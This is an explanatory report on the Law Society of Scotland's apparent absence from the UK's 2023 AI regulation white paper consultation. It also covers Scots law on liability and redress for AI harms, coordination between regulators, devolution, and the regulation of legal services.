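# The Law Society of Scotland and the UK's 2023 AI regulation white paper

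## What did the white paper propose, and what is known of the Society's response?

The Law Society of Scotland is the professional body and regulator for solicitors in Scotland. On 29 March 2023 the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a white paper (a statement of proposed policy) called "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" and invited comments until June. The Society often answers such consultations, but no response from it has been found, nor any document that directly shows it sent one. Its views on AI have to be drawn from papers it wrote for other consultations, at other dates.

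The Law Society of Scotland describes itself in the same way at the front of each response. In its *Copyright and AI* (2025), for example, it says it is the body for over 13,000 solicitors and a regulator that sets and enforces their standards. It also says it speaks for its members and for wider society on human rights and the rule of law, and tries to influence legislation. In England and Wales, the Law Society represents solicitors and the Solicitors Regulation Authority regulates them. The Scottish body does both, so a plan for AI regulation concerns it as the representative of solicitors who use the software and as the regulator that may have to supervise that use.

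The Law Society of Scotland's *Our responses to consultations* says that committee volunteers do much of the drafting with the Society's policy staff, and that requests for responses come most often from the Scottish Parliament and the Scottish Government. The committees are small and specialised. The Society's *Competition Law Sub-Committee*, for instance, has eight solicitor members and seven non-solicitor members, as well as a convener and a secretary from the Society. Several committees may write one response together, and they may answer only the questions they can contribute to. A response on AI could therefore have come from any of half a dozen groups.

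### The government's proposal

The government described AI by two characteristics that, in its view, make it hard for existing law to handle, and did not offer a legal definition. The first is adaptivity. Developers train these systems on data, and a trained system can find patterns and produce results that its makers did not plan, which makes the results hard to explain. The second is autonomy. Some systems take decisions without a person's express instruction or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. Frears, in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation (UK)*, reads the definition as covering technology with either characteristic or both. Ministers preferred this to a list of techniques because a list would soon go out of date, and they left individual regulators free to write narrower definitions for their own fields.

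They also chose to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology as such. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not, on this view, face the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps to diagnose patients. Whoever regulates the setting would judge the risk in it, with five principles as a common guide:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** Systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and the people responsible for them should keep identifying and managing the risks.
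- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to learn when and why an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Fairness.** AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance.** Organisations should oversee the supply and use of AI, with clear lines of responsibility.
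- **Contestability and redress.** A person affected by a harmful AI decision should, where appropriate, be able to challenge it and obtain a remedy.

The fifth principle matters most to a body of lawyers, but the government said that its initial approach would create no new legal rights or routes to redress. A person harmed by an AI system would have to rely on existing legal remedies.

The government proposed that existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, apply the principles with central government support. These regulators included the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority for finance and the Equality and Human Rights Commission for discrimination. The government did not plan to introduce an AI act at first. Ministers argued that rigid rules, written early, could hold back useful products and would be slow to change when the technology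 did. They expected regulators to publish guidance within about a year. After that, they anticipated a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, which would require regulators to take them into account without binding them to a particular result. The government said it would not legislate for this duty if regulators applied the principles well enough without it.

A principle adds nothing to a regulator's powers. A regulator that cannot inspect a system or order a firm to compensate someone still cannot do so after being told to promote contestability, and some uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, have no dedicated regulator at all. Academic respondents noticed how much the plan relied on existing bodies. *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper*, by Sanchez-Graells and colleagues at the University of Bristol Law School, begins with the government's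 claim that it could draw on the skills and capabilities of existing regulators, and distances itself from that claim with the phrase "we are told".

The consultation ran for twelve weeks, from 29 March to 21 June 2023. DSIT asked whether organisations should have to make clear when they are using AI, how people could better contest decisions or obtain redress, and whether the five principles covered the risks. It also asked about the proposed duty on regulators, the central support they would need, and the testing of new products under a regulator's supervision. Lawyers had particular reason to answer the question of whether existing law, combined with the principles, would allocate legal responsibility fairly among the firms that build, supply and use an AI system. One thorough response, *AI White Paper, consultation response*, which Blakely, Diker Vanberg and colleagues prepared for an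 association of technology law academics in Britain and Ireland, runs to 39 pages.

### The government's reply and what followed

The government replied on 6 February 2024, after receiving more than 400 written responses. It kept the five principles and the reliance on existing regulators, and asked some of those regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. In the foreword, the Secretary of State called the government's approach "strongly pro-innovation and pro-safety" and pointed to the new AI Safety Institute, a state body for testing advanced models. *Agile and flexible* (Villegas, 2024), published the next day in the Scottish political magazine *Holyrood*, reported that ministers would not rush to legislate. Ministers conceded that the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems might eventually need binding rules.

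Those ministers left office in July 2024, and a label on the official consultation page, the UK government's *AI regulation*, now attributes it to the Sunak government. The Labour government that followed promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, a narrower aim than a general AI law. It had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025, so regulators were still relying on their existing legal powers.

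### The search for the Society's response

The Society's website sorts its consultation responses under 37 subject headings. Fourteen of the most likely headings for a response to the white paper do not list one. The most likely, *Technology*, has only two entries, from December 2020 and March 2021. The others cover privacy, consumer law, intellectual property, regulation, public policy, constitutional law and human rights. They also include *Competition law*, *Banking, Company and Insolvency Law*, *Contract and Delict law* (delict is the Scots law of civil wrongs, equivalent to English tort), *Civil justice*, *Access to Justice* and *Equalities law*.

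That counts for less than it might seem, because these pages are not complete registers. In February 2023 three of the Society's sub-committees, for competition, banking and privacy law, jointly answered a paper on AI from the financial regulators. The competition page lists the response. The banking page does not, although the banking sub-committee helped to write it, and neither does the technology page, although the subject was AI. Some of the pages also have long gaps. The contract and delict page has no entries between October 2020 and December 2023, and the access to justice page has none between June 2018 and February 2025. Either the committees submitted nothing in those periods or nobody updated the pages, and an outsider cannot tell which.

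The Society's *Journal* is another possible source, because in 2023 it ran a monthly column on the recent work of the policy committees. The June column appeared on 19 June, two days before the consultation closed, and covered private healthcare, charities and a property tax. It may have gone to press too early to mention a response. The columns for July, August, September and October came out after the consultation closed. They covered misogyny, grouse moors, bankruptcy and dog welfare, among other topics, but did not mention the white paper.

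But the column was also selective. The banking page lists a response to the Treasury on financial regulation in July 2023, one to the Department for Business and Trade on company reporting in August, and one to the Scottish Law Commission in September. None of the three appears in the columns from June to October. The column could easily have left out a technical response to a department in London as well.

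There is some reason to think the Society would have wanted to respond. It had written about AI only weeks before the white paper appeared, and it regularly responds to UK departments. Its members were also reading about AI in the June 2023 *Journal*, which carried several pieces on the subject. One of these, *How should we regulate AI?* (Gardner, 2023), compares the British and European plans. But that article gives Gardner's own views, and interest in AI does not prove that the Society made a submission. Volunteer committees have limited time and leave many consultations unanswered. This evidence does not establish whether the Society responded, but its policy team or DSIT could confirm this from their files.

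Readers could easily mistake other bodies' responses for the Law Society of Scotland's missing one. The University of Aberdeen (2023) sent a response from Scotland that same June, suggesting a central AI regulator and regular state testing of how face recognition performs across demographic groups. Confusion with the body for solicitors in England and Wales is more likely, because it calls itself simply "the Law Society". The law firm Collyer Bristow meant that body when it included "the Law Society" in its list of respondents.

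The Law Society of England and Wales published its response at the end of June 2023, asking for more legislation than the government was offering. The response is not evidence of what the Law Society of Scotland thought. According to SCL's *Law Society says that legal sector must play an integral role* (2023), it recommended a blend of adaptable principles and firm legislation that would define high-risk contexts and dangerous capabilities. In the Law Society's *Legal sector must play an integral role in the advancement*, its president, Lubna Shuja, welcomed AI's potential to widen access to justice and asked for a "nuanced, balanced approach" to its use in legal work. The Solicitors Journal's *Legal sector must play an integral role in the advancement* reported that she also asked how the government would deal with discrepancies between sectors and regulators, and how lawyers who work abroad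 should cope with differing national laws. Whittaker, in *The Law Society response to UK Government White Paper on AI Regulation*, advises reading the response in light of the body's role, which is to safeguard the rule of law in the interests of the public and of clients.

### What the Society had said a few weeks earlier

The Society's nearest dated statement on AI regulation before the white paper is the joint response of February 2023. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority had asked nineteen questions about AI in financial services. In the Law Society of Scotland's *DP5/22* (2023), the three sub-committees answered the first three and had no comment on the other sixteen, including those on discrimination and on whether a named senior manager should be accountable for a firm's AI.

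The regulators first asked whether their rulebooks should define AI. The sub-committees thought a definition could help if it could adapt as the technology changed, and they proposed one with two parts. The tool would have to meet a technical threshold for being AI, and the firm would have to use it for, or in direct connection with, its regulated activities. A bank's AI system for managing office staff would meet the first condition but not the second, so the special rules would not apply to it. The sub-committees modelled their proposal on the European Banking Authority's guidelines on outsourcing, which cover work that a firm would otherwise do itself and list some arrangements that do not count.

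This would fit within the white paper's scheme, in which regulators could adopt their own definitions. The answer to the second question would fit too. In it, the sub-committees pointed out that financial firms already had duties towards consumers and duties to keep their services running, and advised restraint in adding rules about AI. These answers do not amount to early support for the white paper, because the sub-committees were not asked about sectors with few existing rules. Financial firms are unusually heavily regulated, and advice to rely on existing rules is much easier to give where there are plenty of them.

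They were more worried about risk. An AI supplier that no financial regulator supervises might hold sensitive data for several competing firms, and a human or software error could leak one firm's pricing to its rivals or distort what customers pay for insurance. They also expected the AI industry to consolidate, leaving many financial firms dependent on a few suppliers, and suggested that regulators might have to consider those suppliers' effect on the whole financial system.

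## Who is liable when AI causes harm, and how can a person in Scotland get redress?

The white paper left the law of liability unchanged. The UK government said that legal responsibility should, in principle, fall on whoever can best identify, assess and reduce a system's risks, but thought it "too soon to make decisions about liability". It said that placing too much liability on businesses that only use AI might discourage them from adopting it. Placing too much on the companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that others adapt, might hold back innovation, because third parties can put those models to so many uses. Ministers also could not tell how the five principles would fit the roles set out in existing statutes. Data protection law, for example, separates the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles the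 data on the controller's behalf, and product safety law separates producers from distributors.

One example in the white paper is an automated triage system that gives a patient wrong medical advice. The paper said liability would be unclear, which could affect the patient's chance of redress. Its only answer was to ask regulators to explain the existing routes to redress and encourage firms to provide simple, even informal, ways to object.

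Asked whether those routes were adequate, most respondents to the consultation said no. Most also doubted that existing law, combined with the principles, would allocate responsibility fairly. According to the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its reply to the consultation, they complained that people often cannot tell when an organisation has used AI on them, and a few pointed to the cost of going to court. They did not agree on a remedy. Just under a third wanted the government to clarify liability, and about a quarter of those who suggested improvements wanted new legislation and regulatory powers. At the government's roundtables, small businesses and civil society groups strongly supported an ombudsman for AI. (The reply names 207 respondents and the Society is not among them, but the list covers only the online survey. It also omits the Law Society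 of England and Wales, whose response appears in the Law Society's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.)

The government agreed that there was "no easy answer". It was considering binding rules for the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems because it thought regulating AI sector by sector did not fairly hold them to account. Its reply did not give injured people a new legal claim.

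### The Society on automated decisions and remedies

The Law Society of Scotland touched on these questions in papers about data protection and consumer law between 2021 and 2024, and was firmest on automated decisions. In 2021, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, gave people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means that significantly affected them. A government taskforce had recommended removing Article 22. The Society's privacy sub-committee opposed the removal in *Data*, a response from November 2021. It said people had to be able to understand what was happening to them and why, and to challenge it, or the public would not trust the technology.

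The sub-committee was particularly worried that software could give gig workers less work, and so less income, without their knowing or having a chance to object. It cited the Italian data protection regulator, which fined the delivery firms Foodinho and Deliveroo after rejecting the argument that decisions about allocating work fell outside the rules. The sub-committee also found the legal duty of "fairness" hard to apply to AI, because there was so little guidance, enforcement or case law. It suggested that representative groups, rather than industry, should publish and regularly update an account of what society considers fair.

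The Conservative government went ahead with a bill to replace Article 22 with a right to human intervention in significant decisions. The Law Society of Scotland's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2023), a parliamentary briefing from December, called for stronger protection. The briefing repeated concerns about provisions that had not changed since the bill was introduced. The Society had already briefed MPs on the bill in April 2023, during the white paper consultation, so it probably held much the same view of automated decisions then.

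The bill fell at the 2024 election and the Labour government brought much of it back. In the Law Society of Scotland's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024), the sub-committee said that November that the protections should be "strengthened not weakened". Its view of the new articles themselves is less clear, because the 2023 briefing had praised the old Article 22 as "important and essential safeguards", and the 2024 briefing used the same phrase directly after describing the replacement. Both briefings questioned the decision to keep stricter limits only where the software uses special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. In 2024 the sub-committee argued that what mattered was the effect of the decision, not necessarily the kind of data behind it. That seems right, because software can refuse someone a mortgage using their postcode and repayment history, neither of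 which is special category data.

The Society also supported requiring organisations to deal with complaints about personal data before the regulator becomes involved. It thought this would let organisations put breaches right quickly and free the regulator for other work. The drawback, which neither briefing discusses, is that a person's first appeal goes to the organisation that made the decision.

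The Law Society of Scotland has said much less about fault and compensation. In March 2021 three of its sub-committees responded to questions about harm from algorithms from the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition and consumer law. *Algorithms, competition and consumer harm* (2021) accepted the authority's list of harms and asked it to pay more attention to privacy. For instance, a firm could infer someone's health from their online activity and use that information to set prices or restrict access to services. But the sub-committees did not comment on five of the eight questions, including whether regulators could deal with the harms effectively, and they wrote nothing about fault, proof or compensation. The 2023 and 2024 briefings do not cover those subjects either.

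The Society has answered other consultations that were more relevant to liability for harm caused by AI. Its *Consumer law* page lists an April 2017 response to the European Commission on producers' liability for defective products, and responses in February 2019 and February 2020 to the Scottish and English law commissions on automated vehicles. All three predate the white paper by at least three years, and the first concerned a directive that the EU has since revised. Even a firm view in one of them would be weak evidence of what the Society thought about AI liability in 2023.

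### What a claimant in Scotland has to prove

Most claims for injury would rely on negligence, which in Scotland is part of the law of delict. The pursuer (the Scottish term for a claimant) must prove that the defender owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. She must show that each of these is more likely than not.

Medicine is one area where AI complicates liability. *AI in healthcare* (Khogali, 2023), an article by a trainee solicitor in the Society's *Journal*, starts from the Scottish case of *Hunter v Hanley*. Under that case, a patient has to show that there was a normal practice, that the doctor did not follow it, and that no ordinarily skilled doctor taking ordinary care would have done the same. A junior doctor can sometimes meet the duty of care by consulting a senior colleague, and Khogali asks whether consulting software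 could count in the same way. IBM's Watson for Oncology once recommended a drug that a patient's medical history ruled out, but an oncologist noticed. If nobody had noticed, the developer could have argued that it relied on doctors to catch such errors, and the doctor could have argued that following the system was reasonable.

The patient must also prove causation, normally by showing that the injury would not have happened but for the defender's fault. That may be impossible if a doctor and a program both contributed. Khogali suggests borrowing from *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw*, a Scottish appeal of 1956 about a worker who developed lung disease from dust. The House of Lords held that he needed to show only that his employer's breach had made a "material contribution" to the disease. The argument is plausible, but the dust built up in the man's lungs over years, and the same reasoning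 less clearly applies to a single wrong recommendation that a doctor either follows or ignores.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 removes the need to prove carelessness. A producer is liable if its product was less safe than people generally have a right to expect and caused injury or damage to private property. Proving the defect can still be difficult. In *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics*, a Scottish patient with a metal-on-metal hip relied on surgeons' concerns about such hips in general and on official notices about the product. He lost in the Supreme Court in 2022 because the statistical evidence did not support his claim about that particular hip. Khogali sees a trend in favour of defenders under the Act. The Act also applies to goods, so it covers a robot with AI inside it but probably not a program supplied on its own.

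Under contract law, a consumer who pays for an app is entitled to satisfactory quality, and one who pays for a service is entitled to reasonable care and skill. But an NHS patient or a job applicant usually has no contract with the company that wrote the software. Contracts between businesses determine which firm in the supply chain finally bears a loss.

A person can seek redress under data protection law without having a contract or an injury. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which give organisations more freedom to take significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. But they must tell the person about the decision, let her make her case and contest the result, and provide human intervention if she asks. Stricter limits still apply to special category data. The person also keeps her older rights to see her data, have mistakes corrected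 and claim compensation for loss or distress that a breach causes.

It is uncertain how thorough the human review must be. Gibson, Macfie and Tariq, in *Scotland’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026-31*, a summary of student research from August 2026, warn that a reviewer who simply accepts the software's answer might satisfy the Act. They point to Robodebt, the Australian welfare scandal, in which human oversight did not prevent unlawful outcomes because the reviewers did not properly question the system's assumptions. However, the Act treats a decision as automated unless it had "meaningful" human involvement, and a court could well expect the same of a review.

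### Illustration: a refused loan in Glasgow

In a hypothetical case, a woman in Glasgow applies online to her bank for £6,000 to buy a car, and the bank's software refuses her within seconds. She borrows from another lender at a higher rate and pays £900 more in interest. She suspects that her credit file includes a previous tenant's unpaid debt.

She should first ask the bank that refused her loan whether software alone made the decision and what information it used, and request a review by a person. She can also ask for a copy of her data, normally free and within a month. If the debt appears in it, she can ask both the bank and the credit reference agency to correct the record. The bank may reply that an employee was meaningfully involved, in which case the rules on automated decisions do not apply, but she still has the right to see and correct her data. The reviewer may also refuse the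 application again, because she has a right to a review but not to the loan.

The bank normally has eight weeks to give its final answer to a complaint. She then has six months to take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, which is probably her best route to the £900. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, so she does not have to prove a legal wrong. It could order compensation if the bank ignored good evidence that the debt was someone else's. Her complaint is likely to fail if the bank applied its usual criteria to accurate information, because lenders may choose which risks to take. If she accepts the ombudsman's final decision, it binds both her and the bank, and she usually cannot sue over the same complaint.

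**The Information Commissioner.** She can also complain to the data protection regulator, which will normally expect her to have complained to the bank first. The 2025 Act provides for a new Information Commission to take over this role. The regulator can order the bank to comply with the law and, in serious cases, fine it, but cannot award her compensation. It may decide that the bank probably broke the rules but only advise it to improve. That finding could still be useful evidence in court.

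For claims of up to £5,000, the sheriff court has a simple procedure meant for people without a lawyer. Her strongest claim is for compensation under data protection law. She would have to prove that the bank breached a particular duty, such as the duty to keep data accurate, and that the breach caused her extra interest or distress. Causation is the weak point, because if the bank would have refused her on her income alone, the false debt did not cause the refusal. If the bank wrongly denied her a human review, it can argue that the reviewer would have made the same decision. If the credit reference agency made the mistake, the bank can avoid liability by proving that it was not responsible, and she would have to claim against the agency instead.

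A negligence claim would be harder still, because courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss and a bank that considers an application does not normally take on responsibility for the applicant's finances. She might have a stronger claim against whoever reported the debt. In *Durkin v DSG Retail*, a 2014 Scottish appeal, the Supreme Court found a finance company negligent for reporting a man to credit reference agencies as a defaulter without checking his claim that he had cancelled the agreement. He received £8,000 for the damage to his credit. Product liability would not help her, since she has suffered no injury or damage to property, and she has no loan contract to sue on because the bank never agreed to lend.

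If she believes the software disadvantages women, or people of her ethnic group, she can bring a claim under the Equality Act 2010 in the same court, normally within six months. Once she proves facts from which the sheriff could infer discrimination, the bank has to disprove it. But a single refusal is weak evidence. She would need the bank's figures on how the system treats other applicants, and perhaps a statistician, whose fee could easily exceed £900.

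### New liability rules, or the existing law?

The most detailed argument for relying on existing law comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology. 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published* reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior English judges, chairs the group, and that it consulted on a draft statement in January and February 2026. The group published the final version on 7 July, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). As its title indicates, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* does not cover Scots law.

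The Taskforce's statement would not help much with the Glasgow loan even if the woman lived in Carlisle. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind it, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it covers harm that nobody caused deliberately and leaves out data protection and the use of AI by public authorities. Within those limits, the Taskforce thinks ordinary law is adequate. A careless user of AI will probably be liable for foreseeable harm, and so will the developer of an application built for a narrow purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model will usually not be liable for uses it could not foresee. However, Out-Law's *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously.

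After the consultation, the Taskforce added that some duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, cannot be passed on to anyone else. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a hospital with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm from an AI tool even if it was not careless in using it. The patient would then avoid much of the dispute between doctor and developer over who was at fault. The final version also says that courts could apply "material contribution" to AI.

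A Scottish court could readily accept this last point, since the leading authority, *Bonnington*, is a Scottish case. So is *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the foundation of modern negligence law in both Scotland and England. The Taskforce's views on negligence therefore have some persuasive value in Scotland, although they bind no court, even in England. Its views on defamation have less, because Scotland has had its own defamation statute since 2021.

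Supporters of the existing law say that victims already have remedies. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises the Taskforce's view that contract, negligence and the other established claims remain available without a special statute. Judges can also adjust these rules case by case, whereas an early statute may make the wrong firm responsible. The white paper's reasoning was close to this. But judges can develop the law only when somebody brings a case. Whittaker notes that very few AI liability cases have reached the courts, and people with small losses have little reason to pay for the first ones.

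The case for new rules is strongest where claimants cannot get the evidence they need. Khogali thinks the current law is inadequate for healthcare and lists several alternatives, including insurance and a no-fault scheme, which would compensate patients without a finding of blame. Parliament has already done something similar for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which applies in Scotland, if an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who does not have to investigate the software. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

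The EU has gone further than the UK on product liability, but it abandoned a separate directive on AI liability. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) compares the Taskforce's approach with the EU's AI Act and revised Product Liability Directive. The revised directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some technically complex cases. The Law Commission of England and Wales intends to review the 1987 Act, including whether it should cover pure software.

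A reform of that kind would help the patient misdirected by a triage program, but not the woman in Glasgow, because her loss is financial. She needs an explanation she can check and a reviewer who is willing to change the answer. The Society argued for both protections in 2021, 2023 and 2024.

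## How should regulators coordinate, and how does the framework fit Scotland's law and institutions?

The white paper relies on existing regulators, so somebody has to keep them consistent with one another. More than 130 people and organisations commented on an earlier version of the plan in 2022, and some described expensive confusion where no regulator was clearly responsible for a problem. The white paper therefore proposed a set of "central functions", which UK government officials would carry out at first. They would monitor whether the framework was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy and look out for new ones. They would also write guidance for regulators, help firms through the rules, inform the public and follow what other countries were doing.

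One example in the white paper is an invented company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job applicants and may discriminate against groups that employers have rarely hired. The government expected the equality, data protection and employment agency regulators to write joint guidance for such firms on how to test for bias, what information to provide and how applicants could object. If a serious risk still fell outside every regulator's remit, the central officials would suggest a remedy, such as extending one. They could only advise, because the government had promised not to undermine the regulators' independence.

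The regulators for competition, finance, personal data and communications already worked together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Ministers thought the forum was not set up to do all the work the framework required, and they accepted that a more independent body might eventually do it better than a government department. A good reason for independence is that DSIT promotes the AI industry and, under this plan, would also judge whether the regulators were too hard or too soft on it.

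By February 2024 DSIT had hired a team to monitor risks. Its AI staff had grown from about 20 in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of that year, including the AI Safety Institute. In its reply to the consultation, the UK government promised £10 million for regulators' skills, a steering committee of officials and regulators by spring 2024, and a review of gaps in regulators' powers. It planned to consult on the risk register during 2024. Much of the coordination work was still only planned, and the government lost office that July.

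### The duty on regulators, and the case for a central one

Some regulators had worried that they had no legal basis for considering the five principles. The proposed duty of "due regard" would have given them one, though a regulator could still have considered the principles and decided that its sector needed no action. In the 2024 reply, ministers put off a decision until they had reviewed the regulators' plans and powers. Neither they nor the Labour government that followed had introduced the duty by the end of 2025.

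The University of Aberdeen group (Živković, Carey and colleagues, 2023) thought the duty to have due regard to the principles was too weak. In *UK Government's Policy Proposals on AI Regulation*, they pointed out that a regulator with such a duty still chooses how much weight to give each principle. If a court found that the regulator had ignored one, the regulator could reconsider and reach the same decision again. They also asked which bodies counted as "regulators", and whether the duty would cover all of a regulator's decisions or only those about adopting AI. They suggested replacing "have due regard to" with "must follow", and sending reports on compliance to Parliament.

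Requiring regulators to follow every principle also creates a problem, because the principles can conflict. The government acknowledged this, and that it may be hard, for example, to check whether an algorithm is fair without access to sensitive data about the people it assesses. A regulator could resolve such a conflict without breaching its duty only if it had to consider the principles rather than follow them all.

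The Aberdeen group offered the central AI regulator as one of three alternatives, alongside sector-specific codes and closer cooperation between existing bodies. The summary at the front, which the group drew up with an AI tool called ChatPDF, makes the regulator look like a firmer recommendation. The group argued that sectors face similar problems in choosing AI systems and applying the rules, so one expert authority could deal with those problems consistently, and public bodies could rely on its approval of a system. The group also wanted a UK-level platform or regulator to handle claims from people harmed by AI.

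The government argued that sector regulators know their fields. A medical device regulator understands clinical risk, while a new authority would have to acquire that knowledge or defer to those who had it. This argument is persuasive for a diagnostic tool, but much less so for recruitment software or a general-purpose model, which may have no specialist regulator. Živković and colleagues did not address the argument directly, leaving blank the questions about the central functions and about whether regulators were best placed to apply the principles.

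The Law Society of Scotland commented on coordination between regulators in December 2023, though not in connection with AI. Its *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill* (2023) is a briefing on a bill that gave the Competition and Markets Authority new powers over the largest technology firms. The briefing listed five other reviews of regulation then under way and urged the government to "simplify, rather than complicate" the system. The Society wanted better cooperation between the competition authority, the financial regulator and councils' trading standards officers, and enough staff to enforce the law. It also thought consumer protection was spread over too many statutes. These views would suit the central functions well enough, but they could also count against a central AI regulator, which would add another body to a system the Society already found complex.

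### Which parliament can change the law?

The white paper has two paragraphs on devolution. The framework would apply to the whole UK and, since it had no statutory force, would not change the division of powers. The government would put the principles into practice through laws that Westminster already controlled, including those on equality and data protection. It promised to consult the devolved administrations on the central functions and the duty on regulators, and to look at devolution again before legislating.

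Under the Scotland Act 1998, the Scottish Parliament may legislate on anything the Act does not reserve to Westminster. Legal Wales (2015) lists data protection, consumer protection, competition, intellectual property and financial services among the reserved matters. Product safety, product liability, employment law and most equality law are also reserved. The Scottish Parliament controls the courts, the health service, the police, the legal profession, and most private and criminal law.

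A single AI system can fall on both sides of this line. Suppose a Scottish health board buys a program that decides which scans a doctor should look at first. The Scottish Parliament could set conditions on how the board uses it, or create a no-fault compensation scheme for patients. But a UK regulator oversees the program as a medical device, and UK legislation governs the patients' data. Only Westminster could extend the Consumer Protection Act 1987 to software supplied on its own. A patient suing the board for negligence would do so in a Scottish court under Scots law.

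In mid-2023 Richard Lochhead, the Scottish minister responsible for AI, complained that the UK government held most of the relevant powers, including those over medical devices, telecommunications and self-driving cars. DIGIT reported that he wanted a summit of the four UK nations as soon as possible. *Develop Ethical and Regulatory Frameworks for AI in Scotland*, the Scottish AI Alliance's progress report on the country's first AI strategy, says the Alliance contributed to the white paper so that UK ministers would consider Scotland's interests. The report describes the UK approach as pragmatic but adds that it raises challenges.

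*Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an academic article on the white paper, argues that tension between Westminster and the devolved nations will make AI governance less effective, particularly for general-purpose systems. That seems plausible, because the same model may help a bank in Edinburgh assess loans and a council answer questions about school places.

Even where Westminster clearly has the power to act, a statute can fail to work as intended in Scotland. The digital markets bill was meant to let courts throughout the UK award exemplary damages in competition cases. These damages punish the wrongdoer as well as compensating the victim. The bill removed a statutory ban on them, which was enough in England because the common law there already allowed them. The Law Society of Scotland explained that Scots common law does not, so Scottish courts would still have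 been unable to award them. The Society feared that claimants would take their cases elsewhere. An AI liability statute could easily contain the same kind of mistake.

### What the Society told Westminster about devolution

In autumn 2023, the Society commented on how Whitehall handles devolution in two responses to parliamentary committees, neither of which concerned AI. In the Law Society of Scotland's *Public Administration and Constitution Affairs Committee* (2023), its constitutional law sub-committee said that departments had become better at considering devolution when they made policy and drafted bills, but had probably lost expertise as staff moved on or retired. It recommended putting the council of the prime minister and the heads of the devolved governments on a statutory footing, so that governments would respect the arrangements and report on them, though it recognised that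 no statute could create trust.

The other response, to the Scottish Affairs Committee, described different policies in different parts of the UK as a natural consequence of devolution. The Law Society of Scotland noted that ministers from the four governments had held 277 meetings in 2022, but that it was unclear how well the new structures were working. The Scottish and Welsh governments still regularly complained that the UK government consulted them too late.

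The response also explains the convention that Westminster does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the Scottish Parliament's consent. The Supreme Court held in 2017 that courts cannot enforce it. Until 2018, the three devolved legislatures had refused consent only nine times, including once in Scotland. The Scottish Parliament has since withheld consent from several bills, most of them connected with Brexit.

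This convention could have affected the duty on regulators. A duty covering only bodies such as the Information Commissioner would not have needed consent, because data protection is a reserved matter. If the duty had also covered regulators in devolved fields, including the Society itself, the UK government would normally have had to ask for consent. The white paper did not define "regulators", so it is unclear whether consent would have been needed.

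The UK Internal Market Act 2020 can also limit the effect of Scottish rules. Goods that a business may lawfully sell in one part of the UK can generally be sold in the others, even if the local rules are stricter. This was central to the dispute over Scotland's deposit return scheme for drinks containers. The Act probably matters less for AI, since the Scottish Parliament cannot set general safety standards for AI products. The Law Society of Scotland (2025) responded to a review of the Act in March 2025, having responded to the white paper on the internal market in August 2020 and briefed parliamentarians on the bill that autumn.

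### Legal services

Regulation of the legal profession is devolved, and the white paper mentions legal services only in a footnote, as an example of a regulatory gap. According to the footnote, regulators oversee only six kinds of legal work, so an AI system could write wills or contracts without supervision by any legal regulator. But the white paper cites the Legal Services Act 2007, which established the system for England and Wales, as TheCityUK, a lobby group for financial and professional services, points out.

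Scotland has a similar gap. The Solicitors (Scotland) Act 1980 makes it an offence for an unqualified person to prepare certain documents for a fee, chiefly those for property transfers, court cases and the administration of estates. It does not cover wills or general legal advice. A company with no solicitors could therefore sell AI-written wills in Scotland, and the Society would have no authority over it. In 2018 the Society called for rules covering legal advice given by AI.

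A client is better protected if a solicitor uses the same software, because the Society can discipline the solicitor. The client can also complain to the Scottish Legal Complaints Commission (SLCC), an independent public body funded by the profession. In 2020 it handled about 1,300 complaints and could award up to £20,000 for inadequate service.

The SLCC considered AI three years before the white paper, when it responded to the Scottish Government's plans for its first AI strategy. The SLCC's *The AI of The Possible* (2020) anticipated complaints about solicitors who used AI and about solicitors who failed to challenge an AI decision that affected their client. The SLCC admitted that it might already be handling cases involving AI without knowing it. It wanted people always to be told when AI was providing a service, even if the software used no personal data. One of its examples was a legal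 advice website that asks only for the details of a transaction.

Its main proposal was to judge AI by results. Since it may be impossible to tell how a system reached a decision, an auditor would compare the decision with what a properly trained professional would have done. Providers would record in advance how they planned to test their systems, including for bias, and how much they would spend on testing. If an insurer used AI to assess lawyers' applications for indemnity cover, for instance, the SLCC could check that somebody was comparing the results with earlier human decisions and publishing the findings. This should work well for hundreds of similar insurance applications, but it would be much harder to apply to advice on an unusual will, where two competent solicitors might disagree.

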